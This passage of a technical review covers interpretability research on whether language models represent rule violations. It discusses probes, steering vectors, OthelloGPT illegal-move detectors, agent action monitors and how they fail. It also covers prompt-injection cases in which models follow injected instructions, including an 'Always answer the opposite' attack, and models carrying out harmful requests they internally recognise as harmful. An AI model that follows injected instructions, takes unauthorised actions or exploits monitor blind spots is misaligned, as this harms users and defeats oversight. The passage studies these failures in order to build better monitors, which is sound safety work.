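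A direction that represented compliance in general should work for both. Heo and colleagues found that their direction had more to do with how a prompt was phrased than with how hard the task or instruction was. The probe may therefore predict failure by detecting wordings that tend to lead to it, rather than by reading a representation of whether the model will comply. A companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, 2025), reports that internal states somewhat improve estimates of whether a model has followed an instruction, but remain inadequate in complex cases.

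### A separate direction for each instruction

A model can represent an instruction without representing whether it is complying. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) illustrates how a model represents an instruction, using a prompt that lists "fruit: mango" and "metal: iron" and then asks for the fruit. If, after the layers that read the instruction, the experimenters replace the question with one about the metal, the model still answers "mango" because it has already started carrying out the original instruction.

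Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, extracted such representations and used them to change responses. They ran a model on the same requests with and without an instruction, such as "answer in lowercase", and averaged the difference in activations at the last token:

v = average of (x with the instruction − x without it)

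They then added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer while the model wrote. For formatting instructions, they chose the multiple so that the activations' component along v matched its average for prompts containing the instruction. This raised the share of responses that met the instruction from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt didn't mention it. With the instruction in the prompt, the four models already complied 60% to 90% of the time, and adding the multiple of v noticeably improved compliance in two of them.

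Stolfo and colleagues computed a different vector for each formatting instruction, though later papers often cite their work as evidence for a single instruction-following direction. Their method did poorly when an instruction varied from prompt to prompt, such as an instruction to end with a given sentence. Averaging over many different sentences probably lost the one the user wanted.

Adding the vector for "do not use the word w" often made the model more likely to use w. In one example, a user asked for the steps of a procedure without the word "step", and the model wrote "By following these steps". Stolfo and colleagues got better results by computing the vector for "include the word w" and subtracting it.

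A model may also break a rule that it hasn't forgotten and that isn't faulty. To represent a ban on a word, the model has to represent the word itself, which can make it more likely to write it. The same thing may have happened when Varshney and Yadav's program listed the withdrawn rules.

Compliance may still have some general component. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a direction linked to expressing values that the prompt asks for, then tested it on unrelated instructions. Steering along it helped models mark gender correctly in translations. It did almost nothing for strict JSON, a data format the models seemed unable to produce reliably, and steering towards compliance can only help with instructions a model is able to follow.

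Steering can also make the output worse. Stolfo and colleagues saw some repetitive or nonsensical responses. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) adjusts the steering strength at each step to avoid this.

### Why probes before and during a response disagree

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, argue against a general signal of compliance. They trained probes to tell successful responses from failed ones on nine tasks, including word counts, banned words, topic, sentiment and formality, in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The probes were right about 50% of the time before the response, which is chance, and 85% to 95% of the time during it. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand.

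Heo and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their probes predicted success fairly well before the response began, but halfway through it their AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.58.

Most of the conflict probably comes from how the two teams obtained their failures. Heo and colleagues labelled responses that the models had produced themselves. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected responses from four language models and from existing texts, then ran each through the model they were probing. Half of their prompt-response pairs were failures, and they made most of these by matching a prompt with a correct response to a different prompt. For example, a sentence that correctly answered a request for 20 words became a failed response to a request for five.

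With this design, probes can hardly succeed before the response, because a transformer's activations don't depend on later tokens. The activations are the same whether a matching or mismatched response follows, so if each prompt appears equally often with both, they contain no information about the label. The chance-level result therefore can't show whether models plan to comply.

The design may also explain why the two teams disagree about the middle of the response. A swapped response often fails from its first words, because it has the wrong topic or tone. When a model fails on its own, it may do so only near the end, by adding a forbidden comma or leaving out a closing phrase, so there may be no violation to detect halfway through.

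### Whether probes detect compliance or just the text

High accuracy during the response is also hard to interpret, because compliance can be judged from the text already written. A program that counts words can check whether a sentence has five of them, so accuracy at this stage doesn't show that the model represents its own compliance.

Swapping responses partly protects against this. The 20-word sentence follows the instruction in one prompt but not in another, so a probe that uses only the sentence can't predict the label. An accurate probe needs activations that combine the text with the instruction. For tasks such as word count, the high accuracy therefore suggests that the model represents whether the text follows the instruction.

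The protection is weaker for other tasks. Almost any sentence avoids the word "house", so a correct response to a different word ban would rarely break this one, and the failures must have come from somewhere else. For JSON, the example of a failure is malformed text, which a probe could detect without information about the instruction. Probes for both tasks passed 90% accuracy within the first few layers, which is consistent with their relying on simple cues in the text.

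Rocchetti and Ferrara also measured how active their probes' directions were on ordinary text without any instruction. In Llama, activity was mostly low, as it should be for a signal about compliance. In Qwen, it was often higher than on the tasks, so those directions apparently reflect general features of language.

Even a real match signal doesn't establish that a model monitors itself. Most of the texts came from other sources, so the probes mostly measured how a model reads responses it didn't write. Monitoring would also require the signal to affect what the model writes next. Rocchetti and Ferrara deleted the directions that the probes used, but they measured the effect on other probes, not on the model's output. A better test would be to shift the signal towards "violated" mid-response and check whether the model tries to correct itself.

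The evidence against a single general signal is stronger, though not decisive. A probe trained on all nine tasks was right 68% of the time in Gemma, 72% in Llama and 63% in Qwen, averaged over layers and positions. Probes trained on single tasks averaged about 75%, 76% and 71%. Probes transferred unevenly between tasks. Llama's topic probe was right 78% to 87% of the time on sentiment and banned words, while other probes worked only on the task they were trained on.

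The two teams' results on different types of instruction agree more than their conclusions suggest. Heo and colleagues' probes failed on new types, and Stolfo and colleagues needed a separate vector for each type. A violation detector would probably have to learn each type of constraint separately.

### Constraints learned in training

Some constraints come from training and never appear in the prompt. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from example recipes that used substitutes, and another from a reward for leaving the ingredients out. When each model was asked which ingredients it would use, the original left out all five for 4% of dishes and the trained versions did so for about 90%.

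However, the trained models could hardly state the rule. When asked which traditional ingredients they would avoid, they named on average 0.16 and 0.07 of the five, compared with 0.48 for the original model. They also began to omit the ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use. The original model mentioned at least one for 93% of dishes, and the two trained versions did so for 36% and 14%. The trained versions seem to have learned to avoid certain words in any context rather than learning a rule about their own recipes, so a model can comply with a constraint without representing it as one.

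Agarwal also trained probes to predict, before the recipe began, which of the five ingredients the recipe would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, only slightly better than the 77.4% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. The model's own answer about which ingredients it would use was more accurate, at 87.8%.

Nearly all of the probe's advantage came from soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal points out that the probe may simply detect the type of dish, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe wouldn't contain soy sauce even if no one had banned it.

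A bigger problem is that the recipes in the probe test left out garlic only 19% of the time. On a plain request for a recipe, the trained models left out all five ingredients, including garlic, for more than 90% of dishes. The recipes therefore can't have come from either of the models that learned the constraint. The probe result seems to describe a model that wasn't following the constraint, so it doesn't show whether a learned constraint is decodable.

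### A search for features that detect bad grammar

Grammar is another set of rules that models learn in training. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched for internal features that respond to violations of these rules. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one word. The pairs cover 13 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement.

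Hardy and Padó applied sparse autoencoders to six models, from GPT-2 small to a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. They picked the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences and switched them off. If these features detect violations, switching them off should have three effects:

- ungrammatical sentences become more probable
- grammatical sentences stay about as probable as before
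- ungrammatical sentences gain more than grammatical ones

Only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, clearly passed all three tests. The first test was easy to pass, but the features usually affected grammatical sentences too, so they probably reflect something broader, such as how natural a sentence sounds.

However, the third test was stricter than its description. The formula compares how probable the two sentences are after the features are switched off, when it should compare how much each sentence's probability changed. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, switching off the features raised the log probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 and that of the grammatical ones by 0.229. Although the ungrammatical sentences gained more, the phenomenon failed the third test because the grammatical sentences were still more probable. It also failed the second test, so correcting the formula wouldn't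 make it pass overall, but other phenomena might pass.

Sparse autoencoders failed in a chess network where linear probes worked, so failing to find a representation of a violation with sparse autoencoders is weak evidence that models lack one.

### Recognising a forbidden request and carrying it out

The clearest use failure would be for a model to represent an action as forbidden and take it anyway. Prompt injection is close to this. In these attacks, a document or web page that the model is processing contains instructions that the user never gave and that the model should ignore.

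*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after training to follow instructions. In both versions, a probe at the first layer perfectly separated prompts with injected instructions from ordinary requests (AUROC 1.00), even though training reduced how often the model followed the injected instructions from 65% to 28%.

A perfect score at the first layer suggests that the probe detected wording. A first-layer detector scored 0.888 against harmless texts chosen to be harder to tell apart. A model may also detect an injected instruction without representing it as something it shouldn't follow, especially before it has been trained to refuse.

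Zhao, Huang and colleagues offer better evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, which refuse most harmful requests but sometimes accept one or refuse a harmless one. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting markers after the instruction. Then they checked whether the activations for each mishandled request were more like those for harmful requests the model refused or those for harmless requests it accepted.

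| Mishandled request | At the end of the instruction, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction reflect whether the request is harmful, and a few tokens later they reflect what the model is about to do. So when a model accepts a harmful request, the error often occurs after it has correctly represented the harm.

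Clusters could form because harmful requests share certain words, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the model's activations directly. They took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", although either shift could make the model refuse the original request.

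The result for the harmfulness direction is the more convincing of the two. If that direction only promoted refusals, it should have favoured "No", but it had the opposite effect. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether answering "No" counts as refusing. The reply was that the refusal direction works mainly by promoting words typical of refusals. If so, it might promote "No" directly, and the unchanged answer wouldn't show that the model's assessment of the request had stayed the same.

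A model could also represent a request as harmful without representing any rule against helping, much as a person can recognise that an activity is risky without thinking it is banned. These experiments support the claim that models sometimes carry out requests they represent as harmful, but they don't establish that the models represent their own responses as violations.

If the separation between harmfulness and refusal causes some violations, linking the two should prevent them. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple their harmfulness and refusal directions, both in the prompt and during the response, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. That fits the idea that these models recognise more harmful requests than they refuse, although extra safety training might have helped even without the coupling.

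## Detecting illegal moves from OthelloGPT's activations

People disagree about what is harmful, so when the rule is to refuse harmful requests, it is hard to test whether a model represents its own response as a violation. In Othello, a program can list the forbidden squares exactly. Cao and colleagues used this to look for signs of the violation itself in OthelloGPT's activations, rather than for errors on the decoded board.

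### Three classes of illegal move

The table shows how they classify illegal moves, with examples from the position after Black's C4 and White's E3, where Black is to move.

| Class | Why the move is illegal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied square | The square already holds a disc | C4, E3 |
| No flanking | The square is empty, but neither player could flank a disc from it | D3, H8 |
| Out of turn | Only the opponent could flank a disc from it | B4 |

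White could play B4, because it would flank the black discs on C4 and D4, but Black can't.

Detecting each class of illegal move requires different parts of the state. A move to an occupied square always repeats an earlier move, while recognising a move that flanks nothing also requires the discs' colours. Recognising a move out of turn requires knowing whose turn it is as well. This isn't recorded directly in the list of moves, because the same colour moves twice in a row when the other player has to pass.

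Cao and colleagues created examples by taking games of random legal moves and replacing one move with an illegal one. The earlier moves stayed the same, so the legal and illegal versions of a position differ by a single token. A probe therefore can't succeed by detecting a late stage of the game or an unusual board.

A second set of tests split each game at one move into up to nine versions. One kept the original move, two had other legal moves, and up to six had illegal moves of different kinds. The rest of the game stayed the same in every version, so even after a legal replacement, the later moves no longer fit the board. So the tests compared illegal replacements with legal ones, which caused the same mismatch.

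### Probes trained to recognise illegal moves

Cao and colleagues trained the probes on activations after layer 5, at the token of the move being classified. They used 480 games for training and 160 others for testing. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and had an AUROC of 0.942. Another linear probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three classes of violation with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

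The four-way probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64 compared with an average of 0.77 over the four classes. This is surprising, because a short program could find these violations by looking for a repeated move, and Nanda and colleagues could read which squares were empty almost perfectly from the first layer. One explanation is that the probe has to combine the square being played with whether that square was already occupied. A linear probe can't do this for all 60 squares unless the network has already combined the two, and training didn't reward the network for doing so, since no training game repeats a move. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

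Cao and colleagues also compared the directions that the probes read, and found that those for the three violations all point away from one another. They attribute this to the fact that a move can belong to only one class. But much of this separation follows from how they computed the directions. They subtracted the average of the four classes from each one, so the four results add up to zero. Four vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3, whatever the network represents.

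### Shorter steps after an illegal move

A probe of this kind needs labelled examples of violations, which may not exist for other tasks. Cao and colleagues therefore also built a detector that needs only legal games. It measures how far the activations move from one token to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

Here z_t is the vector of 512 numbers after layer 5 at move t, and d_t is the step length. Since typical step lengths change over a game, the detector compares each one with steps at the same point in legal games:

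g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the step length at move t. The minus sign gives short steps a high score. If steps at move 20 had a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 2 (invented figures), a step of 15 would score 1.5.

A violation should show up as a sudden change from normal steps to short ones. Because a single step is noisy, the detector averages g over the suspected move and the three moves after it, then subtracts the average over the four moves before it. It multiplies the difference by √2, which keeps the spread of the final score near 1 if the steps vary independently.

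On 500 games, each with one move between moves 10 and 34 replaced, this score had an AUROC of about 0.68. The AUROC was highest for moves that flank nothing, at about 0.76, and lower for moves onto occupied squares, at about 0.60. The scores of legal and illegal moves overlapped heavily.

Cao and colleagues don't explain why an illegal move should shorten the step. Perhaps the network's record of the board changes less, because a move that flanks nothing flips no discs. That wouldn't explain why moves to occupied squares are harder to detect than other illegal moves. They neither flip nor add a disc, so they should be the easiest. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell whether illegal moves would also shorten the steps in another network.

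They tried two other measurements, the length of the activation vector and the angle between consecutive steps. Step length did best in eight of the nine spaces, even though they let the other two count either high or low values as suspicious, whichever worked better. The angle never exceeded an AUROC of 0.569. The vector's length rose after a violation in some spaces and fell in others, so it is useless without labelled violations to show which direction is suspicious.

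Eight of those spaces came from sparse autoencoders, each with 8,192 features. Cao and colleagues matched them so that roughly 180 to 260 features were active at a time, then measured step length in the features instead of the activations. The best of the eight, a gated autoencoder, raised the AUROC to about 0.75. Choosing the best of eight on the same 500 games inflates that figure a little, though probably not enough to explain the whole gain.

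The detector needs examples of illegal moves only to set its alarm threshold. Cao and colleagues chose 0.618, the value that best separated legal from illegal moves in their labelled test games. At that threshold, the detector caught 65.8% of illegal moves and correctly passed 68.3% of legal ones. These rates were measured on the same games used to choose the threshold.

### How often the network breaks the rules unprompted

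The experimenters inserted all of these illegal moves. Of the 1,000 games the network generated by itself, 885 were legal throughout and 115 contained at least one illegal move, a rate of 11.5% (95% interval 9.5% to 13.6%).

The main text of the paper gives a different figure, a probability of 7.1% at move 58, and describes it as the next-token probability of an illegal move. That sounds like the risk at a single move, but the appendix defines it as a cumulative probability over the game so far:

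1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_t)

Here p₁ is the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves at the first turn, p₂ is the total at the second turn, and so on. The number calculated from these probabilities can only grow during a game, so its rise towards the end is not evidence that late moves are riskier.

The 7.1% is lower than the 11.5% at least partly because it is an average over only the games that are still legal at that point. Games drop out at their first illegal move, and the games that drop out probably had higher risks than the rest. The 11.5% is the better estimate of the chance that a generated game contains a violation.

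Spread evenly over 58 moves, an 11.5% risk per game gives the rate of about 0.2% per move mentioned earlier:

1 − 0.885^(1/58) ≈ 0.0021

### How many alarms would be true

As in the invented game record at the start, violations this rare mean that most alarms are false. If π is the share of moves that are illegal, d the share of illegal moves detected, and f the share of legal moves wrongly flagged, then

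share of alarms that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For the step-length detector, d is 0.658 and f is 1 − 0.683 = 0.317. The table applies these rates to 100,000 moves, of which 210 are illegal. Cao and colleagues don't give d and f separately for the supervised probe, so its row is based on the assumption that the probe is right on 89% of both legal and illegal moves.

| Detector | Illegal moves flagged | Legal moves flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
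|---|---|---|---|
| Step length | 138 | 31,633 | 0.4% |
| Supervised probe | 187 | about 11,000 | 1.7% |

Only about one step-length alarm in 230 would correspond to an illegal move. A move that sets off the alarm is about twice as likely to be illegal as an average move (0.658/0.317 is roughly 2), but illegal moves are so rare that almost all alarms would still be false. The detector would flag about 16 of the 50 moves it can score in each game. If the network always played its top choice, which Li and colleagues found to be illegal 0.01% of the time, only one alarm in 4,800 would be correct.

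The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 31.7% to about 0.14% for half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) similarly argues that false alarms are the limiting factor for detectors of rare events in computer security.

Detectors with much better scores have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that look for AI agents acting on an attacker's instructions. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacked, only 7.6% of its alarms would be true. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) points out that a detector's detection and false-alarm rates can carry over to a new setting, but the share of true alarms changes with how common the events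 are.

The calculation for OthelloGPT assumes that rates measured in the first 34 moves hold for the whole game. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that the detector works as well on the network's own illegal moves as on inserted ones.

### Inserted moves and the network's own mistakes

OthelloGPT's activations depend only on the list of moves, so the same illegal move in the same game produces the same activations whether the experimenters inserted it or the network generated it. But the illegal moves that experimenters insert are very different from those the network generates.

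Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 positions the network gives almost no probability to any illegal move, and in the other 10 it gives one illegal move a probability of 20%. It would then make about two illegal moves per 1,000, close to the real rate, all from those 10 positions. If an experimenter inserted illegal moves at random, nearly all of them would be moves the network would never play.

The probe may therefore detect that a move is unexpected rather than that it is illegal. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that the activations of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, track how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's own prediction. Shifting the activations towards higher surprise made the model less certain about the next token, so the model also uses this information.

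The four-way probe separated the three classes of violation fairly well, which would be hard to do with a single scale of surprise, so the activations probably contain more than surprise. They also encode the board state, and the probe could be combining surprise with information about which squares are full.

Cao and colleagues don't compare their detectors with a simple baseline, the probability that the network gave the move before it appeared. On average, the network spreads about 0.2% of its probability over some 50 illegal squares, while it typically gives a legal move around 10%. That probability alone should separate inserted illegal moves from legal ones better than either detector does. It would fail on the illegal moves in the example that the network gave a 20% probability, because they look as likely as legal ones, and a detector that relies on surprise would fail on them too.

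The network trained on championship games could help researchers distinguish surprise from illegality. They could test whether a probe separates the network's illegal moves from bad legal moves that were equally unlikely. If it did, the probe would be detecting more than surprise.

Research on chat models gives another reason to expect worse results on a model's own mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same errors into either the user's message or the model's own response. Across 14 models, the share of correct final answers was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's response. Models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, even when Tsui moved those errors into the user's message. OthelloGPT's input isn't divided into user and model messages, so the first result doesn't apply to it directly. The second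 result is consistent with the idea that models find their own errors harder to recognise than errors chosen by someone else.

The detectors also can't flag an illegal move until it has been made. The supervised probe uses the activations at the illegal move, and the step-length score needs three more moves after it. In the tests, those three moves came from the original game, but in practice the network would choose them itself.

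The signs of an illegal move don't last long either. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues replaced a move in each game with a legal or illegal one and let the network continue the game. More than eight moves later, the activations differed from those of the original game by about the same amount in both cases, with a gap of at most 0.5%.

### Predicting an illegal move from the position before it

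Explaining the network's own illegal moves would require activations from one move earlier, when it has the position but hasn't yet moved. The decoded board can't be scored after that point, because the rules don't define the board after an illegal move.

Cao and colleagues checked how the decoded board changes after legal moves. In 1,000 positions, they compared a move that flips exactly one disc with another legal move that leaves that disc alone. The probe's scores for the disc differed by about 14 between the two moves. A difference of 5 between two colours already means more than 99% confidence in one of them. The decoded board therefore follows the flipping rule closely in ordinary play, but this doesn't show whether it was correct just before the network's own illegal moves.

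Collecting those illegal moves would take little computing time. At the measured rate, about 8,700 generated games would include 1,000 with a violation, and Cao and colleagues generated their 1,000 games in only minutes on one graphics processor. For each illegal move, researchers could decode the board just before it and compare it with the boards before legal moves at the same stage of other games. This would give the two quantities defined at the start, the risk of a violation when the board is correct and when it is incorrect, for unprovoked violations. Balogh and Jelasity came closest to this in chess, but they used opponents that tried to cause errors and decoded the board only from the last layer.

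Because the moves are drawn at random, it is partly luck whether a particular game contains an illegal one. A better target for a probe would be the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, which a program can calculate exactly at every position. Researchers could also remove chance by studying only the cases where the network's top choice is illegal, but at a rate of 0.01% they would need about 10 million moves to find 1,000 cases.

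There is some precedent for predicting failures this early. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations recorded before language models had written anything. The probes predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics or programming problem, with an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings. However, the probes were partly detecting how hard the problem was. An Othello probe could similarly learn that some positions are hard without detecting what the network has got wrong.

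Decoding the board and the model's next move separately would be more informative. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) does something similar for sums. One probe decodes the answer the model is about to give, another decodes the correct answer, and a disagreement between them predicts a mistake. The paper's error detectors were right 80% to 90% of the time in later layers.

A program could compute the legal moves on the decoded board and flag the network's next move if it is not among them. It would catch an illegal D3 if the decoded board correctly showed D4 as black, but miss it if the board wrongly showed D4 as white. The violations it caught would be possible use failures, and many of those it missed would be state errors.

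## Warning of a violation before the action takes effect

Checking a move against the decoded board prevents a violation only if the check finishes before the move takes effect. An alarm can come before the model starts its output, while it writes, or after it has written an action but before another program carries it out. A chatbot's text may reach the user as the model writes it, so checking the finished text in time is possible only if the developer holds it back. An agent's command to delete a file does nothing until a program runs it, so an alarm after the command is written but before it runs is often early enough.

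Warnings are less accurate when they come earlier. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of simulated tasks that differ in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, which decides whether the agent may take a certain action. They trained linear probes on four open-weight models to forecast unauthorised actions. The forecast had an AUROC of only 0.58 right after the agent had read the deciding fact, but 0.94 once the agent had finished its reasoning for a turn and was about to write the command. Part of this difference may be unavoidable, because models usually pick their words partly at random, and no probe can detect the result of a random choice before it is made.

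Alarms during writing have the problem that readings jump around. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes on seven reasoning models to predict from the prompt and the written reasoning whether the final response would be harmful. A probe that read only the latest token changed its estimate by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. An alarm with a fixed threshold would keep switching on and off. They got a steadier signal by keeping the largest value so far in each of the probe's internal dimensions:

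z_t = max(z₁, …, z_t)

With this change, the average AUROC rose from 0.720 to 0.925.

### Checking an action against the real state

Once an agent has written a command, a monitor can often check it without reading any activations. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), a customer service agent tries to refund an order, but the rules allow a refund only after the returned goods have arrived. The monitor recorded at an earlier step that the customer hadn't shipped them yet, so it blocks the refund.

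*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general procedure. The monitor holds back the proposed action and works out the state it would lead to:

next state = Δ(current state, proposed action)

Here Δ is a program that applies the action to a copy of the state. If the next state breaks the policy, the monitor discards the copy and sends the agent an explanation. For instance, if an agent has 100 dollars left and tries to spend 120, the next state has a budget of −20 dollars, so the monitor blocks the purchase.

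In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on coding agents. They first examined 4,398 past runs and found 9,595 commands that couldn't work as intended, about 8% of all commands, mostly because a file or a piece of code didn't exist where the agent expected it. Their monitor extracts such assumptions from each command and checks them against the actual files before the command runs. On 2,508 actions labelled by experts, 94.0% of its alarms were correct, and its F1 score of 0.817 implies that it caught about 72% of the faulty commands. The check took a median of 1.5 milliseconds.

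The 94.0% figure could be lower in everyday use, because the test actions came from failed runs that Shan and colleagues had already searched for signs of failure. A missing file isn't a broken rule in the usual sense, but the same kind of check could enforce a rule against deleting a file that another program has open.

A monitor with access to the true state can block a violation whatever its cause. For example, it blocks a refund for goods that have not arrived, whether the agent has their status wrong or has it right and ignores it. Activations become useful when no program has recorded the relevant facts, such as when a user mentions in conversation that a certain colleague must not see a document.

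### Four ways to use activations

The table compares four designs for a monitor that reads activations. The last two columns show which designs catch a use failure and which catch a shared state error, where the agent has the state wrong and the probe reads the same wrong state.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Shared state error | Use failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Decoded state, proposed action, explicit rules | Permitted or forbidden, with the reason | Missed | Caught |
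| Violation probe | Activations, after training on labelled violations | A risk score | Caught only if the activations show some other sign | Caught if it resembles the training examples |
| Disagreement score | Decoded answer and the model's output | A score for how strongly they conflict | Missed | Caught |
| Change detector | Activations over several steps, compared with normal runs | A score for how unusual the change is | Caught only if the change is unusual | Caught only if the change is unusual |

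As in Othello, a rule check misses a violation if the rule would permit the action in the decoded state. If the refund agent mixes up two orders and its activations wrongly represent the goods for order 4821 as received, the check approves the refund. The check would still stop the refund if the probe read a correct record while the agent acted on a different, wrong one. If only the probe is wrong, the check may raise a false alarm about a permitted refund.

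The disagreement score misses the same cases. It is easiest to use when the state determines a single right answer, such as when a prompt pairs each person with one task. If many actions are permitted, someone has to specify which of them conflict with the decoded state, which turns the design into a rule check.

A violation probe needs no explicit rules, so it is attractive for constraints that are hard to write down. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes using one probe to estimate whether the agent needs a tool and another to estimate how risky its next tool call is, then allowing the call, sending it for review or blocking it based on the results. However, such a probe may learn to detect something that only accompanies violations in the training data.

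A change detector can flag rare permitted events and may miss routine violations. The step-length detector that Cao and colleagues built for OthelloGPT also responds too late to give advance warning.

### Decoding who does what

A rule check depends on decoding the facts correctly. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) developed a way to decode whole statements, such as "Greg works as a nurse", from the activations of Tulu-2-13B, a chat model based on Llama 2. One probe per possible statement would mean a huge number of probes, so they split the task into two steps.

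They first trained one linear probe for each category (names, countries, occupations and foods). At every token, it reports either a value, such as "nurse", or nothing. A similarity score then decides which person each value belongs to:

d(x, y) = xᵀ U S² Uᵀ y

Here x and y are the activations at two tokens, U contains 50 directions that carry information about which words belong together, and S gives each direction a weight. The method assigns "nurse" to the name with the highest similarity.

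To find the directions, Feng and colleagues removed the information that linked each person to a country, so the model could only guess between two countries. They then measured which pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a country, made the right answer more likely. When they swapped the activations along these directions between two people, the model swapped their countries in its answers. The model therefore uses this information, at least for simple sentences.

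The probes were trained on simple sentences about two people, with three facts about each, and tested on similar sentences, short stories with the same facts, and Spanish translations of the stories. Each text was also tested with "Always answer the opposite" in front of it, an instruction an attacker might add. The table shows how often the model's answers and the probes got all six facts right.

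| Text | Model's answers | Probes | Model's answers, with attack | Probes, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% | 7% | 98% |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 6% | 24% |

The attack ruined the answers but hardly affected the probes. A rule check or disagreement score can catch this kind of case because the facts remain readable while the output goes wrong. But the model may be following an instruction, so its wrong answers don't show that it failed to use the facts.

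Without the attack, asking the model worked better than probing it. A rule check that needed all six facts from a story would have at least one wrong almost half the time, but most individual facts were right, so a check that needed only one would do better.

The probes also made some of the same errors as the model. In another test, the text stated the gender of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the probes were more accurate when the genders matched the stereotype, though the effect was smaller for the probes. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both how the model represents the facts and how it answers questions about them. A rule check could catch errors that arise when the model answers, but it would miss many that are already in its representation of the facts.

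None of these texts changes a fact after stating it. In the experiments with boxes and lists, facts that changed were much harder to decode, so these results probably overstate how well the method would track an agent's changing situation.

### Probes that read the situation instead of the action

In 2026, Fomin, David and LeVi reported three negative results for probes that try to detect misbehaviour before a model acts. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated two constructed sets of prompts (AUROC 1.000). But it never fired in 143 contexts from just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where Sinha had supplied the start of the response and the model went on to act unsafely. Sinha's best probe for future behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801. Sinha concluded that such probes detect the situation a model is in, not what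 it is about to do.

Sinha shows how this can happen to a monitor, using prompt injection attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. Of 280 three-step cases, the model followed the attacker's instructions at the third step in 141, received the instructions but didn't follow them in 99, and faced no attack in 40. Sinha trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the other 139.

The probe raised an alarm before every one of the 141 unsafe actions. It also raised one in all 99 cases where the model resisted the attack and in 18 of the 40 cases without an attack. Only 55% of its alarms were correct, compared with 50% if it had raised one in every case.

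The overall AUROC of 0.736 hides this. The probe ranked attacked cases above clean ones perfectly, but among attacked cases its AUROC for unsafe actions was only 0.629. Weighting the two results by the number of safe cases gives

(40 × 1.000 + 99 × 0.629) / 139 ≈ 0.736

Even a detector that could tell only whether there was an attack, and guessed the rest, would score 0.64.

Sinha then trained new probes on only the 240 attacked cases, so they could no longer predict unsafe actions by detecting whether an attack was present. The best probe predicted unsafe actions before the third step with an AUROC of 0.853, or 0.795 when tested on tasks that were not in the training data. The same approach gave AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.912 on two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. So a probe can carry information about the coming action, provided its training data prevents it from relying on the presence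 of an attack. Sinha did not rerun the experiments of Fomin, David and LeVi, so this is only a possible explanation of their results.

Reading activations offered little advantage here, because a simple classifier based on the words in the visible text scored 0.855, and 0.780 on new tasks. When Sinha asked the model how likely it was to comply with the attack, its estimates scored only 0.615.

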